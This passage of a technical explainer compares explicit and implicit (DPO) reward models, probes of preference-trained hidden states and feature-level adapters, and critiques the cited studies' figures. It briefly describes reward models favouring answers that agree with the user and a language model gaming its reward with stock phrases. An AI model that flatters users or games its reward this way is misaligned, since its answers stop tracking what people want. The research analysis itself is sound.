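| "Certainly" | 20% → 13.4% | −0.040 | (0.9, 0.5) | +0.9 |
| "Nope" | 10% → 6.7% | −0.040 | (−0.9, −0.5) | −0.9 |

The explicit model now gives "Certainly" a higher reward than "Nope", although neither was in the training pair. In the implicit model, the logits of these two tokens haven't changed, but both have lost probability to "Yes". The reward of "Certainly" has therefore fallen, even though it means the same as the preferred answer. The reward of "Nope" has fallen by the same amount, so the implicit model still doesn't rank either answer above the other.

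The coefficients give the same result. For "Certainly" they are −0.30 when paired with "Yes" and −0.20 when paired with "No", a difference of −0.10. For "Nope" they are −0.20 and −0.10, which is also a difference of −0.10.

The starting probabilities determine whether the paraphrases gain or lose probability. If "No" had started at 60% and "Yes" at 10%, the same step would have raised the probabilities of "Certainly" and "Nope" by about a quarter each, because "No" would have lost more probability than "Yes" gained.

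Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this for one-token answers. The implicit model's accuracy stays at exactly 50% on pairs of tokens that were not among the training answers, however long it trains. With enough training, the explicit model correctly ranks at least the pairs that the best separating direction in the hidden states ranks correctly.

The proof assumes the word-level view. It holds the implicit model's hidden states fixed, so training can change only the scores of words. It shows how poorly such a model would generalise, but ordinary training changes every layer, so only experiments can show whether real implicit models behave this way.

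### Agreement in different words

The researchers took prompts from a dataset that asks a model whether it agrees with a statement, using 80 for training and 40 for testing. The chosen answers always agreed, in one of four wordings such as "A truthful reply is yes", and the rejected answers always disagreed, as in "My judgement: no". The researchers trained both types of reward model from four small language models, updating all the weights and using three random seeds each. They then tested the reward models on paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope".

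Both types were 100% accurate on the original wordings, even for new prompts. On the paraphrases, the explicit models stayed at 100%, while the implicit models fell to 1.9% for new prompts and 2.2% for the training prompts.

An accuracy of 2% is far worse than guessing, so the implicit models consistently preferred the wrong answer, perhaps because of how the paraphrases were worded. Two of the four rejected answers in training began with "My judgement", and both agreeing paraphrases begin with "My response". A model that had learned to avoid opening with "My" would prefer the disagreeing paraphrases, which begin with "I lean". With other paraphrases, the accuracy might have been closer to 50%. The models would still have depended on particular words, but 2% probably isn't typical of how implicit models handle paraphrases.

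The explicit reward models succeeded because the language models already represented agreement in a way that covered the new wordings, so reward training only needed to attach a score to it. Before any reward training, Razin and colleagues computed the direction in the language models' hidden states that best separated the original chosen answers from the rejected ones. This direction also ranked all of the paraphrased pairs correctly in the instruction-tuned models, and about 97% of them in the base models. This is some of the clearest evidence that reward training reuses existing concepts, although agreement is an easy concept and the answers were only a few words long.

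### Chat answers in paraphrase, French and Spanish

In the second experiment, the researchers trained both types of reward model on 2,000 pairs of ordinary chat answers from UltraFeedback. They started from six instruction-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and used three seeds for each. To test the reward models, they had GPT-4.1 rewrite both answers in 200 unseen pairs with as little overlap in wording as possible, and also translate them into French and Spanish. Of 40 paraphrases they checked by hand, 39 kept the original meaning. They also tested the reward models on new subjects, using two sets of maths pairs and one of code pairs.

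| Test set | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, original wording | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| UltraFeedback, French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| UltraFeedback, Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| RewardBench maths | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| RewardBench code | 75.4% | 83.0% |

The explicit model did better on the paraphrases in all 18 comparisons. Razin and colleagues conclude that implicit models rely more on superficial cues from tokens. The averages support a weaker version of this claim. The explicit models led by 10.6 points on the original wording and by almost the same amount, 10.8 points, on the paraphrases. Translation lowered the explicit models' scores by 9 to 11 points and the implicit models' scores by only about 3. If reliance on words were the whole reason for the gap, rewording the answers should have widened it.

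The researchers explain the gap on the original wording by noting that unseen answers also use different words from the training answers. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the gap narrowed in French and Spanish. The implicit models had less accuracy to lose. As a share of the margin over guessing, paraphrasing hurt them more (a 46% loss, compared with 26% for the explicit models), but translation into French hurt the explicit models more (42% compared with 21%).

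An implicit reward model that had learned only the value of particular English words should also score close to 50% in French. The tested models scored 61.6%, so they had learned something that survives translation. That could be meaning, but it could also be an answer's length, layout, numbers or names, which survive translation too.

The results on maths and code are harder to reconcile with the word-level view, which predicts that training carries over to a new subject only where the same words or formats recur. After training on general chat, the implicit models beat the explicit ones by 22 points on one maths test and by 8 points on code, and they tied on the other maths test. When the researchers instead trained both types on 1,000 maths pairs from RewardMATH, the implicit models were again better on code (74.0% compared with 60.4%), and neither type did better than chance on chat answers.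 The explicit models' advantage with paraphrases therefore didn't carry over to new subjects, for reasons that Razin and colleagues leave open.

At least one of the maths results, the implicit models' 73.7%, may partly reflect a preference for answers in LaTeX boxes. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) point out in *reWordBench* that in every RewardBench maths pair, the chosen answer puts its result in a LaTeX box and the rejected one puts it under an "Answer" heading. When they swapped the two formats, a reward model's accuracy could drop from above 95% to 73%.

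The same problem affects a result that favours explicit models. After training on RewardMATH, explicit models scored 98.8% on RewardBench maths, while implicit models scored 51.5%. Razin and colleagues count this as a test of rewording. The code results don't have this problem, so they are better evidence that implicit models can do well on a new subject.

### Checking an answer without being able to write it

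A rival explanation for the gap, unrelated to wording, is that an implicit reward model has to learn both to produce answers and to check them. It is also a language model, so raising an answer's reward makes it more likely to write that answer. It might therefore do worse on tasks where checking an answer is easier than producing one.

Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but computer scientists know of no efficient method for finding one in every network. They generated 1,000 networks of ten points for training and 200 for testing. In each pair, the chosen answer was a valid route and the rejected one was not. Razin and colleagues trained both types of reward model from Pythia-1B, a small language model.

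The implicit models ranked 99.3% of the test pairs correctly, slightly more than the explicit models' 98.0%. But the implicit models evidently learned to judge routes without learning to write them, because when the researchers had them write a route for each network, none was valid, even for the training networks.

This is possible because the implicit reward measures how much an answer's probability has changed, even if that probability stays tiny. The researchers prove that the total probability of correct answers needs to grow by a factor of at most e^(δ/β) for every correct answer to outscore every incorrect one by a reward margin of δ. When δ and β are both 0.1, that factor is about 2.7. If a model writes a valid route once in a million attempts, its implicit reward could come to rank every valid route above every invalid one while the model still writes a valid route fewer than three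 times in a million.

They also ruled out two technical explanations. The gap remained when the explicit model averaged the hidden states over the whole answer instead of using only the last one, and also when the implicit model used no reference model.

A third type of reward model shows that the point in the text where the reward is computed also matters. This type processes an answer followed by a question about whether it is correct, and the reward is the probability of the word "Yes". It had a perfect score on the paraphrased statements of agreement and scored 66.7% on the paraphrased UltraFeedback answers, close to the explicit models. It handles paraphrases even though its reward is a word probability, probably because the model has processed the whole answer by the time it predicts "Yes" and can use everything its hidden state contains about that answer. Training that acts on word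 probabilities can therefore still depend on what an answer means.

### What follows for DPO and RLHF

When Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO, they left open how well it generalises compared with training on an explicit reward, though their early results suggested that the two were similar. Razin and colleagues suggest that reliance on tokens may be one reason DPO often does worse. However, their experiments measured how well models judge answers, whereas DPO models are used to write them. One good answer is enough when writing, so a model that has learned to answer "Yes" doesn't also have to make "Certainly" more likely. Poor generalisation to paraphrases matters more for rejected answers, because a model that has learned to avoid one wording of a harmful answer may still write another.

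In RLHF, if the language model writes "Certainly" during training and the explicit reward model represents that answer much like "Yes", the answer gets a high score and becomes more likely. The reward model's ability to recognise meaning can therefore affect the language model through each sampled answer. Explicit models also separated good and bad answers by a wider margin relative to the spread of their scores, which earlier theoretical work links to easier reinforcement learning.

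But a language model could earn high scores by using a few stock phrases that the reward model happens to rate well, without learning the concept that the reward model uses. So even if a reward model handles paraphrases, the language model trained on it may not follow the same preference in new situations. Testing this requires training language models on the two types of reward and then examining what they write, which Razin and colleagues did not do.

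A language model's probabilities are also a poor guide to what it learned. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, measured ranking accuracy, which is how often a finished model gives the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one. Most of the models they tested, including Llama 2 Chat and several DPO models, scored below 60% on common preference datasets. On one dataset, four models scored 40% to 42%, partly because chosen answers tend to be longer, which lowers their total probability. Adjusting for length raised those scores only to 53% or 54%. Chen and colleagues calculated that perfect training should usually have brought the models above 90%. When they trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO, it had corrected less than 10% of the wrong rankings by the time its loss on held-out data was lowest.

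These figures can understate what the models learned from the preferences, because ranking accuracy compares the final probabilities, while the implicit reward measures how much they changed. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −60 and the rejected one −40. Training raises the chosen answer to −58 and lowers the rejected one to −45. These are the same changes as in the first DPO example, so with β at 0.1 the implicit reward is again 0.7 higher for the chosen answer, and the loss is again 0.403. Yet the rejected answer is still about 440,000 (e^13) times as likely. To reverse the ranking, training would have to close the whole gap of 20, which requires a loss below 0.127.

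Ranking accuracy therefore depends heavily on the reference model, and a low value could result from word-level change, the reuse of old concepts or a new rule. Chen and colleagues don't recommend it as a measure of quality either. Early in DPO training, ranking accuracy rose with the share of the model's answers that a GPT-4 judge preferred. Later, the model kept matching more of the labelers' rankings, but the judge rated its answers lower.

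### Shortcuts in explicit reward models

Explicit reward models are also sensitive to wording. They lost 6.5 points on the UltraFeedback paraphrases. Wu and colleagues tested ten leading reward models on 28 kinds of changes that should not affect how two answers are ranked, such as typos, added quotation marks and paraphrases. Accuracy fell substantially across the models, in many cases below chance.

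Wu and colleagues trained a standard reward model and found that paraphrasing lowered its accuracy by 5 to 7 points on chat and reasoning and by 11.8 points on safety. They then trained a second version to also give similar scores to paraphrases of the same answer. This version lost only 3.9 points on safety and was more robust to other kinds of changes not seen in training, but it was less accurate on the original safety pairs (78.9% compared with 84.6%). Some of the sensitivity to wording therefore comes from how developers train these models and isn't a fixed property of the explicit formula.

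In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) studied which patterns explicit reward models learn from human preference data. For each of two datasets, they trained 25 copies of a 1-billion-parameter reward model, each on a different random subset, so that each preference pair was in 20 subsets and missing from 5. If the models rank a pair correctly only when it was in their training data, they must have memorised it. If they also rank it correctly when it was missing, they have learned something from other pairs that applies to it.

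In one dataset, with answers from 21 language models, the reward models learned to favour the style of particular language models. They had to memorise many of the pairs in which a person preferred an answer from a less favoured model. In the other dataset, they learned patterns linked to the recruitment round that a labeler came from. On unseen pairs, they generally favoured longer answers and answers that did what the user asked, so they had to memorise cases in which people preferred a short answer or a refusal. These are correlations, and Verhoeven and colleagues didn't intervene on the models' hidden states to find the cause. The estimates are also noisy, because each pair was left out of only five runs.

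*One Bias After Another* (2026) finds similar shortcuts in stronger models. All five reward models it tested favoured answers that agreed with the user, although this bias was much weaker in the four newer models than in the older one. In the models' hidden states, the bias lay along the same direction as the reward, so simple linear corrections couldn't easily remove it.

Correcting for length can also make a reward model worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes two methods that weakened the link between length and reward. Both lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where labelers preferred the longer answer. Length is sometimes a sign of quality, so a reward model that doesn't use it loses useful information.

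Some shortcuts fit the word-level view, such as the preference for exclamation marks (as in "Sure!") listed in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026). But most of the others don't depend on particular words. An answer can be long on any topic and in any language. To favour answers that agree with the user, a reward model has to relate the answer to the user's opinion. A model that uses these shortcuts has learned something general, though not what its developers wanted. Paraphrase tests can easily miss such shortcuts, because a paraphrase of a long, flattering answer is usually still long and flattering.

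## Reading learned preferences with probes

Paraphrase tests show which answers a model ranks correctly, but not where the ranking comes from. Another approach is to train a probe on the hidden states of a preference-trained model and see whether it can recover the preference. If the probe succeeds, the hidden states contain that information, though the model may have had it before preference training and may not use it.

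### A reward made from a word list

With human preferences, nobody knows the true reward. If a probe disagrees with the labelers, the probe may be poor, the model may have learned something else, or the labels may be noisy. Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, got round this by training small models on a reward they could write down. It came from VADER, a list of words that people had rated from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive), with ten ratings per word. The models continued the openings of film reviews, and the reward for a text was

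reward = sum of the word ratings ÷ 5, kept between −10 and 10

A review with "great" (3.1), "loved" (2.9) and no other listed words gets a reward of 1.2. The formula ignores grammar, so "loved" adds just as much in "nobody loved it". A model could therefore learn the reward perfectly by learning only the word values, while one that reused its concept of a favourable review would sometimes be wrong. Researchers can also compare the probe's estimate for each word with the word's known true value.

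The researchers trained Pythia-70m, Pythia-160m and GPT-Neo-125m on this reward with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm OpenAI used for InstructGPT. They use the term "learned feedback patterns" for the changes in a model's activations that help it earn more reward. They also trained these models and Gemma-2b with DPO on two other tasks. One used Anthropic's pairs of answers, in which the preferred answer was the more helpful and harmless one, and the other used pairs in which the preferred answer was the more toxic one.

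### How well the probes recovered the reward

To look for the learned reward, Marks and colleagues picked the five feed-forward layers whose weights had changed most. They passed these layers' activations through sparse autoencoders and trained the probes on the output. For the word-list task, they built sets of three sentences, such as "That movie was great", "That movie was okay" and "That movie was awful". The probe's target was the distance between the activations for the positive or negative word and those for the neutral word, with a minus sign for negative words. For example, if the activations are (1, 1) for "okay", (4, 5) for "great" and (1, −1) for "awful", the targets are +5 and −2. This assumes that the more a word's reward differs from neutral, the further its activations are from those of a neutral word.

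The probe's estimates barely matched the true ratings. The researchers compared the two with Kendall's tau, the share of word pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. It was 0.093 for Pythia-160m, 0.042 for Pythia-70m and 0.023 for GPT-Neo. Only the Pythia-160m result was clearly distinguishable from chance (p = 0.014), and even there only about 55% of pairs were in the right order.

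The probes were much better at telling positive words from negative ones, giving the correct sign to 76% to 82% of positive words and 84% to 92% of negative ones. But the researchers had built the signs into the probes' targets, so this shows only that the activations distinguish positive words from negative ones, as they probably did before training. This accuracy is also hard to reconcile with the reported tau. If half the words were positive, signs this accurate would give a tau of at least about 0.3, even with words of the same sign in random order. Either the word list was extremely unbalanced between positive and negative words or one of the figures is wrong.

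The estimates were worse for words that the trained model rarely wrote. That fits word-level learning, because a model gets feedback in reinforcement learning only on words it produces. But small models may represent rare words poorly, which would make those words harder for any probe to read.

On the two DPO tasks, the probes were at least 99.8% accurate, but the test was easy. The researchers rewrote each text in positive, neutral and negative versions, based on how toxic, dangerous or biased it was. Since a distance can't be negative, a text's label depended only on which version it was. The probes therefore had to separate texts written to differ in harmfulness, much as Lee and colleagues' toxicity probe did in GPT-2 before any preference training.

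The study did not run the same test on the original models, because its baseline was a probe with random weights. The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison is a side experiment that used a sentiment classifier as the reward. GPT-4 described 50 autoencoder features from Pythia-70m, and 21 descriptions mentioned opinions or reviews of films after training, up from 13 before. Marks and colleagues caution that all the sample texts were film reviews, which may have skewed the descriptions.

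They also switched off the features that GPT-4 considered relevant to the word-list task. The average reward fell from 1.95 to 1.69 in Pythia-160m and from 2.07 to 1.96 in Pythia-70m, and stayed at 1.43 in GPT-Neo. These features therefore accounted for little of the reward, and even the small drops are hard to interpret without a test that switches off random features.

### Six training methods compared

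Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, did probe models before and after training. They started with three assistant models of 3 to 4 billion parameters (SmolLM3-3B, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct) and trained each on UltraFeedback with DPO and five other methods, using LoRA on the attention layers:

- PPO (proximal policy optimization) has the model write answers, then makes their tokens more or less likely depending on whether the reward was better than expected, with a limit on the size of each update.
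- GRPO (group relative policy optimization) has the model write several answers to the same prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average.
- SimPO (simple preference optimization) resembles DPO but drops the reference model and compares the answers' average log-probability per token, aiming for a fixed margin between them.
- ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) combines SFT on the chosen answer with a penalty that shrinks as the odds of that answer rise relative to those of the rejected one.
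- KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization) learns from single answers labelled good or bad, using a formula based on a theory of how people weigh gains and losses.

The researchers took the hidden state at the last token of the chosen answer and subtracted the hidden state at the last token of the rejected answer. If the two states are (3, 1) and (1, 2), the difference is (2, −1), which gets the label 1. The reversed difference, (−2, 1), gets the label 0. They trained a linear probe at every layer on differences from 10,000 pairs and reported the accuracy at the best layer.

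| Training | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 76.6% | 84.4% | 89.0% |
| KTO | 92.2% | 95.8% | 97.0% |
| GRPO | 81.8% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| PPO | 76.6% | 84.7% | 89.0% |
| SimPO | 76.6% | 84.6% | 89.1% |
| DPO | 76.7% | 80.3% | 84.7% |
| ORPO | 76.9% | 78.6% | 85.4% |

KTO and GRPO made the preference easier to read in all three models, while PPO and SimPO changed almost nothing. DPO and ORPO made it harder to read in Llama and Qwen but not in SmolLM.

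Sinha and colleagues attribute KTO's result to a heavier penalty on bad answers than on good ones. But they set KTO's separate weights for good and bad answers both to 1, so their runs had no such imbalance.

The researchers attribute DPO's result to rotated features, based on a crosscoder. Rotation alone can't explain it, because they trained a new probe for each model. If DPO had rotated all the hidden states together, the new probe's direction could have rotated with them, with no loss of accuracy. DPO must have weakened the preference signal or mixed it with other information. For ORPO, the crosscoder results suggest that many shared features became weaker. However, in four of the six Llama runs, including ORPO's, the crosscoder explained less of the hidden states than the researchers' own minimum. The artefacts that Minder and colleagues describe are a separate problem.

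### How a probe can score too high

Mirrored differences like these can produce very misleading scores. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) corrects its earlier version, which reported that a probe could pick the human-preferred answer 84.5% of the time. Kirin had used both the difference and its reverse as examples, then divided the examples at random between training and testing. A probe that has memorised the label of (2, −1) automatically gets (−2, 1) right, so many of the test examples were training examples with the signs flipped. Once Kirin kept both versions of each pair on the same side of the split and fixed a problem with shortened texts, accuracy was about 61%. Picking the longer answer was right 52% of the time.

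Sinha and colleagues used the same kind of mirrored examples in five-fold cross-validation, and they don't say whether they kept both versions of a pair in the same fold. Their probes had 2,000 to 3,000 weights, enough to memorise a good part of 10,000 pairs. If they split the mirrored examples at random, every score in the table is too high. The differences between methods could then partly reflect how easy each model's hidden states are to memorise.

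The probes for different methods also used different data. The standard version of UltraFeedback pairs each preferred answer with one randomly picked rejected answer, while another version keeps all of the rejected answers, according to Hugging Face's *preference datasets for dpo*. The researchers used the first version for DPO and SimPO and the second for PPO and GRPO, so the version alone can't explain why DPO did worse than SimPO or why GRPO did better than PPO. KTO, however, had its own version, made up of separately labelled answers rather than pairs. Some or all of its advantage could come from those data, and it is unclear how the researchers formed differences from them.

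They also contradict themselves about which hidden state they used. The main text describes the one at the last token of the answer, but the appendix describes the one at the last token of the prompt. The appendix can't be right for ordinary pairs, because a model processes the prompt before the answer. The hidden state at the end of the prompt would be identical for both answers, so every difference would be zero and the probe could do no better than chance.

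### What a change in readability means

If the scores are roughly right, a probe could already read the preference fairly easily before this training began. That fits the idea that the training reuses existing concepts, but the starting models were already finished assistants, so the signal could have come from pretraining, SFT or earlier preference training. Kirin found a weak signal in the base Ouro-2.6B, which had only been pretrained. A probe was right 55.5% of the time on that model, and 56.5% and 57.0% of the time on two versions fine-tuned from it. These figures come from an earlier procedure that gave scores four to five points too low.

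The probe may be detecting length or formatting rather than a judgement of quality. In UltraFeedback, the preferred answer has a higher average rating for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions, and such an answer may also be longer or better formatted. Sinha and colleagues report no comparison with simple rules like Kirin's test of answer length, so a high probe score is compatible with all three views of what preference training teaches.

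A drop in readability also doesn't mean that a model learned less. On MT-Bench, a test in which another language model rates answers out of 10, DPO slightly improved the two models whose preferences had become harder to read, from 6.33 to 6.45 for Llama and from 7.35 to 7.39 for Qwen. KTO slightly lowered the scores of all three models. SimPO produced the best Llama model, with 6.62, while leaving readability unchanged. Most of these differences are small enough to be noise, and they don't suggest that more readable preferences lead to better answers.

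ORPO badly damaged two of the models, lowering Llama's score to 2.12 and Qwen's to 5.41. It was run at ten times the learning rate used for DPO, which may explain the damage. The lower readability in these models could be part of that general damage and have little to do with how ORPO handles preferences.

DPO can also teach a preference without making it detectable in the hidden state at the last token of an answer. That state mostly helps predict the next token, and DPO's loss doesn't require it to encode how good the answer is. A model could therefore get better at writing preferred answers while the probe gets worse at recognising them. Wehner and Fritz found a similar pattern with toxicity, which became rarer in the model's answers and harder to detect in its hidden states.

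*Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) switched off individual attention heads and feed-forward blocks, instead of using probes, and measured how the model's preference for a target answer changed. For the same prompt, some components increased that preference and others reduced it. Switching off a single component sometimes reversed the outcome. DPO substantially changed these effects and could weaken the opposing ones, but didn't always remove them. A probe could easily miss such a change, because the same information can remain in the hidden state while its influence on the output grows or shrinks.

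Zhang and colleagues also froze models that had been through SFT or instruction tuning and trained small adjustments to the output of a few components. The adjustments had between 256 and 16,384 trained parameters, and the resulting models were competitive with released DPO models, though the comparison did not match training data or computing power. This is better evidence of reuse than a probe's accuracy, because such a small adjustment probably has to rely on abilities the frozen model already has.

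### Two oddities in the autoencoder results

Sinha and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders on the starting models, picked one strongly active "anchor" feature in each, and measured how active it was after fine-tuning. They report that ORPO suppressed this feature in Llama and Qwen, but two details of their account can't be right as stated.

The researchers describe autoencoders with 4,096 features, but the anchor features have the numbers 15,132, 6,910 and 10,154, which are too high for a dictionary of that size. The researchers may have used a larger autoencoder than the one they describe, or taken the numbers from their crosscoders, whose dictionaries were eight times as wide as the hidden states. The stated training settings are also inconsistent, since training on 200,000 tokens in batches of 2,048 takes about 98 steps, but the learning rate was supposed to rise gradually over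 the first 100. Without the correct settings, readers can't tell how well the autoencoder was trained or which feature the researchers measured.

The second problem is that the typical activation of Qwen's anchor feature reportedly fell by 400% under ORPO. Feature activations in this kind of autoencoder can't go below zero, so they can't fall by more than 100%. The researchers may have meant that the original activation was four times the new one, which would be a 75% fall (from 8 to 2, for example), or that it was 400% higher than the new one, which would be an 80% fall. Either would be a large drop, and the model's answers had also become much worse.

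The anchor features have only numbers, with no description of the text that activates them. So even a correctly measured drop would not show whether ORPO had weakened a preference, a writing style or something common to almost all text.

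## Whether style or honesty features carry the preference signal

Unlike Sinha and colleagues' work, *The Anatomy of Alignment* (Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues, 2025) used features that already had descriptions. The study labelled some as style features, such as punctuation and list formatting, and others as alignment features, such as honesty, ethics and harm. It let preference training adjust a model only through its features, and measured how much each group contributed.

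They conclude that the training rewards style as a stand-in for quality, which is close to what the word-level view predicts.

### An adapter that turns features up and down

The researchers froze two finished chat models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Gemma-2-9B-it, and attached a published sparse autoencoder to layer 12 of each. The autoencoders have about 65,000 features for the smaller model and 16,000 for the larger one. The researchers trained only an adapter, a single layer of weights that takes the hidden state at each token and sets how far to turn each feature up or down. They trained it on UltraFeedback answer pairs, ranked by a reward model, using the SimPO loss, which compares the answers' average log-probability per token.

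For each feature, the adapter computes a raw value, a weighted sum of the numbers in x plus a constant. If the raw value lies within a learned threshold of zero, the feature stays as it is. Otherwise the adapter moves the raw value towards zero by the threshold and uses the result as the adjustment:

new strength = old strength + adjustment, or 0 if that is negative

new hidden state = x + sum of (new strength − old strength) × feature's direction

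In a toy model with three features, suppose the hidden state at one token is (2.1, 0.4) and every threshold is 0.3.

| Feature | Direction | Old strength | Raw value | Adjustment | New strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List formatting | (1, 0) | 2.0 | 1.3 | +1.0 | 3.0 |
| Honesty | (0, 1) | 0.5 | −0.9 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Politeness | (0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The honesty feature loses only 0.5, because its strength can't go below zero. The new hidden state is (2.1, 0.4) + 1.0 × (1, 0) − 0.5 × (0, 1) = (3.1, −0.1), which the frozen layers above take as input. In the real models, a penalty on the size of adjustments kept most of them at zero, and the adapter adjusted an average of 95 features per token in the 2B model and 58 in the 9B model.

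The adapter's adjustments depend on the hidden state, so they can differ between a maths question and a joke. The adapter reduced the 2B model's loss from 6.99 to 2.58. When the researchers instead added one fixed vector everywhere, based on the average difference between chosen and rejected answers, the loss fell only to 5.39 at best. This counts against Raina and colleagues' picture of preference training as a single shared shift, although a fixed vector trained on the preference pairs, as in *YaPO* (2026), might do better than an average.

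The design can show which existing features are most useful for telling preferred answers from rejected ones. It can't test whether training creates a new general rule out of new features, because the adapter can only use features in the dictionary, and *Steering LLMs?* (2026) notes that such dictionaries aren't guaranteed to be exhaustive.

### The effect of switching off each group

After training, Ferrao and colleagues switched off the adapter's adjustments to one group of features at a time and measured the loss again.

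| | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 6.99 | 6.09 |
| Full adapter | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Alignment adjustments off | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Style adjustments off | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| Both off | 5.45 | 4.10 |

With these training settings, a model that gave both answers the same average log-probability per token would have a loss of about 5.0. Removing the 2B model's style adjustments therefore returned it to roughly no preference. The 9B model, however, kept more than half of its improvement even with both groups turned off, which means features with neither label produced much of the improvement.

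To compare the groups, the researchers divided each rise in loss by the number of features with that label in the dictionary. For the 2B model:

- style: (5.12 − 2.58) ÷ 15,391 = 0.000165
- alignment: (2.63 − 2.58) ÷ 11,143 = 0.0000045

The ratio is about 37. For the 9B model:

- style: (3.21 − 2.46) ÷ 1,889 = 0.000397
- alignment: (2.67 − 2.46) ÷ 2,920 = 0.000072

This ratio is 5.5, which Ferrao and colleagues describe as nearly 6, though their sensitivity analysis gives it as 4.83.

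Adding the adapter also changed which features were active. In the 2B model, the share of style features rose from 19% to about 50% (a 155% increase), while the share of alignment features fell from 23% to about 13% (a 44% decrease). In the 9B model, the style share rose from 12% to about 42% (a 256% increase), and the alignment share fell from 19% to about 9% (a 54% decrease).

Ferrao and colleagues interpret this as the adapter suppressing alignment concepts, but that may be a misreading. It isn't clear whether the new shares count the model's features after steering or the adapter's adjustments. The averages suggest they count adjustments. The 9B model normally has about 130 active features per token, and turning its usual mix into the new one would take around 70 changes, but the adapter made only 58. If the shares do count adjustments, the adapter adjusted alignment features less often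 than the model normally uses them, and it could still have turned many of them up.

### Why the ratios are uncertain

Dividing by the number of features in the dictionary is an odd choice, because the adapter adjusts fewer than a hundred of them at a typical token. If the shares describe adjustments, the 9B adapter makes about 24 style adjustments and 5 alignment adjustments per token. The loss then rises by 0.031 for each style adjustment and 0.041 for each alignment adjustment, so each alignment adjustment has slightly more effect. In the 2B model, each style adjustment still has about 13 times the effect of an alignment adjustment.

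The loss also favours features that act on many tokens. Suppose that in a 200-token answer, a punctuation feature raises every token's log-probability by 0.05, while an honesty feature raises the log-probability of only one decisive word, "no", by 4. The punctuation feature then raises the average log-probability per token by 0.05 and the honesty feature by only 0.02, although only the honesty feature changes what the reader learns.

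The two groups can also partly compensate for each other. In the 9B model, switching off the alignment adjustments raised the loss by 0.21 when the style adjustments were on and by 0.89 when the style adjustments were off. Averaging each group's effect over both orders of switching off lowers the per-feature ratio from 5.5 to about 3 in the 9B model and from 37 to about 10 in the 2B model.

The 2B result has another weakness. Even without the adapter, the features labelled as style account for 46% to 53% of total feature strength in that model, compared with 16% to 21% in the 9B model. Ferrao and colleagues think many of the 2B model's style features mix style with other things. The ratio of 37 may therefore mean only that the adapter depended on the model's most active features.

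The reliability of these numbers depends on the labels. The feature descriptions came from the website Neuronpedia, were written by language models, and had no quality scores. Another language model, DeepSeek V3, sorted the descriptions into groups. One of the researchers checked 300 descriptions per group for each model without seeing DeepSeek's labels. Agreement ranged from 0.448 to 0.764, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

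DeepSeek's labelling errors could bias the ratios in either direction. Of the 49 features in the 2B sample that DeepSeek labelled as alignment, the researcher agreed on 27. If the wrongly labelled features in both groups had no effect, the researchers calculate that the ratios would fall to 22 and 3.1. But in the 9B sample, DeepSeek missed 44 of the 67 features that the researcher considered style, so style may matter more in that model than the figures suggest. The "alignment" label also included violence, political bias and refusals, and the study has no separate result for honesty.

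In both models, style adjustments probably reduced the loss more than alignment adjustments did. There is much weaker evidence that a typical style feature matters many times more than a typical alignment feature. Google had already tuned both models as assistants, so their use of features for harm and honesty may have needed little further change.

### What the adapted models wrote

The adapter's own answers were badly presented, which suggests it had not learned that well-presented answers are better. When the researchers asked for actors who had started on Broadway, the answer ran words together and was full of bold markers, underscores and East Asian characters. On AlpacaEval, in which a language model judges answers to open-ended questions, the 9B model's win rate fell from 34.7% to 0.2%. Its accuracy on grade-school maths problems fell from 75.7% to zero.

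Yet this adapter had a lower preference loss (2.46) than a 9B model that SimPO's developers had fully fine-tuned (2.74). The fully fine-tuned model still solved 77.8% of the maths problems. Similar losses can evidently come from very different changes, so the adapter may have relied on different features from those that ordinary fine-tuning uses. The comparison is less clear for the 2B model, because the researchers' own full fine-tuning also cut its maths accuracy, from 53.5% to 4.4%.

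Ferrao and colleagues suspect that the adapter pushed style features to extremes because SimPO has no KL penalty. In their three printed examples, about Broadway, the names of US states and music from the 1920s, the same five features were the most strongly steered, in the same order. The features' descriptions include legal terms, the start of a document and mathematical notation, none of which is an obvious sign of a good answer about 1920s music. The adapter may have learned to steer features that happen to separate chosen from rejected answers, without improving the model's own answers.

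The researchers also trained new adapters that could not adjust style features. The new 9B adapter reached a loss of 2.62, which is 96% of the original improvement, while the 2B adapter reached 3.90, or 70%. The larger model could therefore improve almost as much without the features labelled as style, although its original adapter had relied on them. Scores on TruthfulQA rose from 56.1% to 60.1% in the 2B model and from 62.1% to 62.8% in the 9B model. The 9B model's maths accuracy recovered to 18.6%, but the 2B model's fell further, from 7.1% to 2.0%.

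The new adapters still changed style in the everyday sense. The unmodified model began one answer with "The origins of US state names", while a model with one of the new adapters wrote "The genesis of American state appellations". The style label had covered mostly formatting, and the new adapter could still change the tone through other features.

### Conversational phrases instead of formatting

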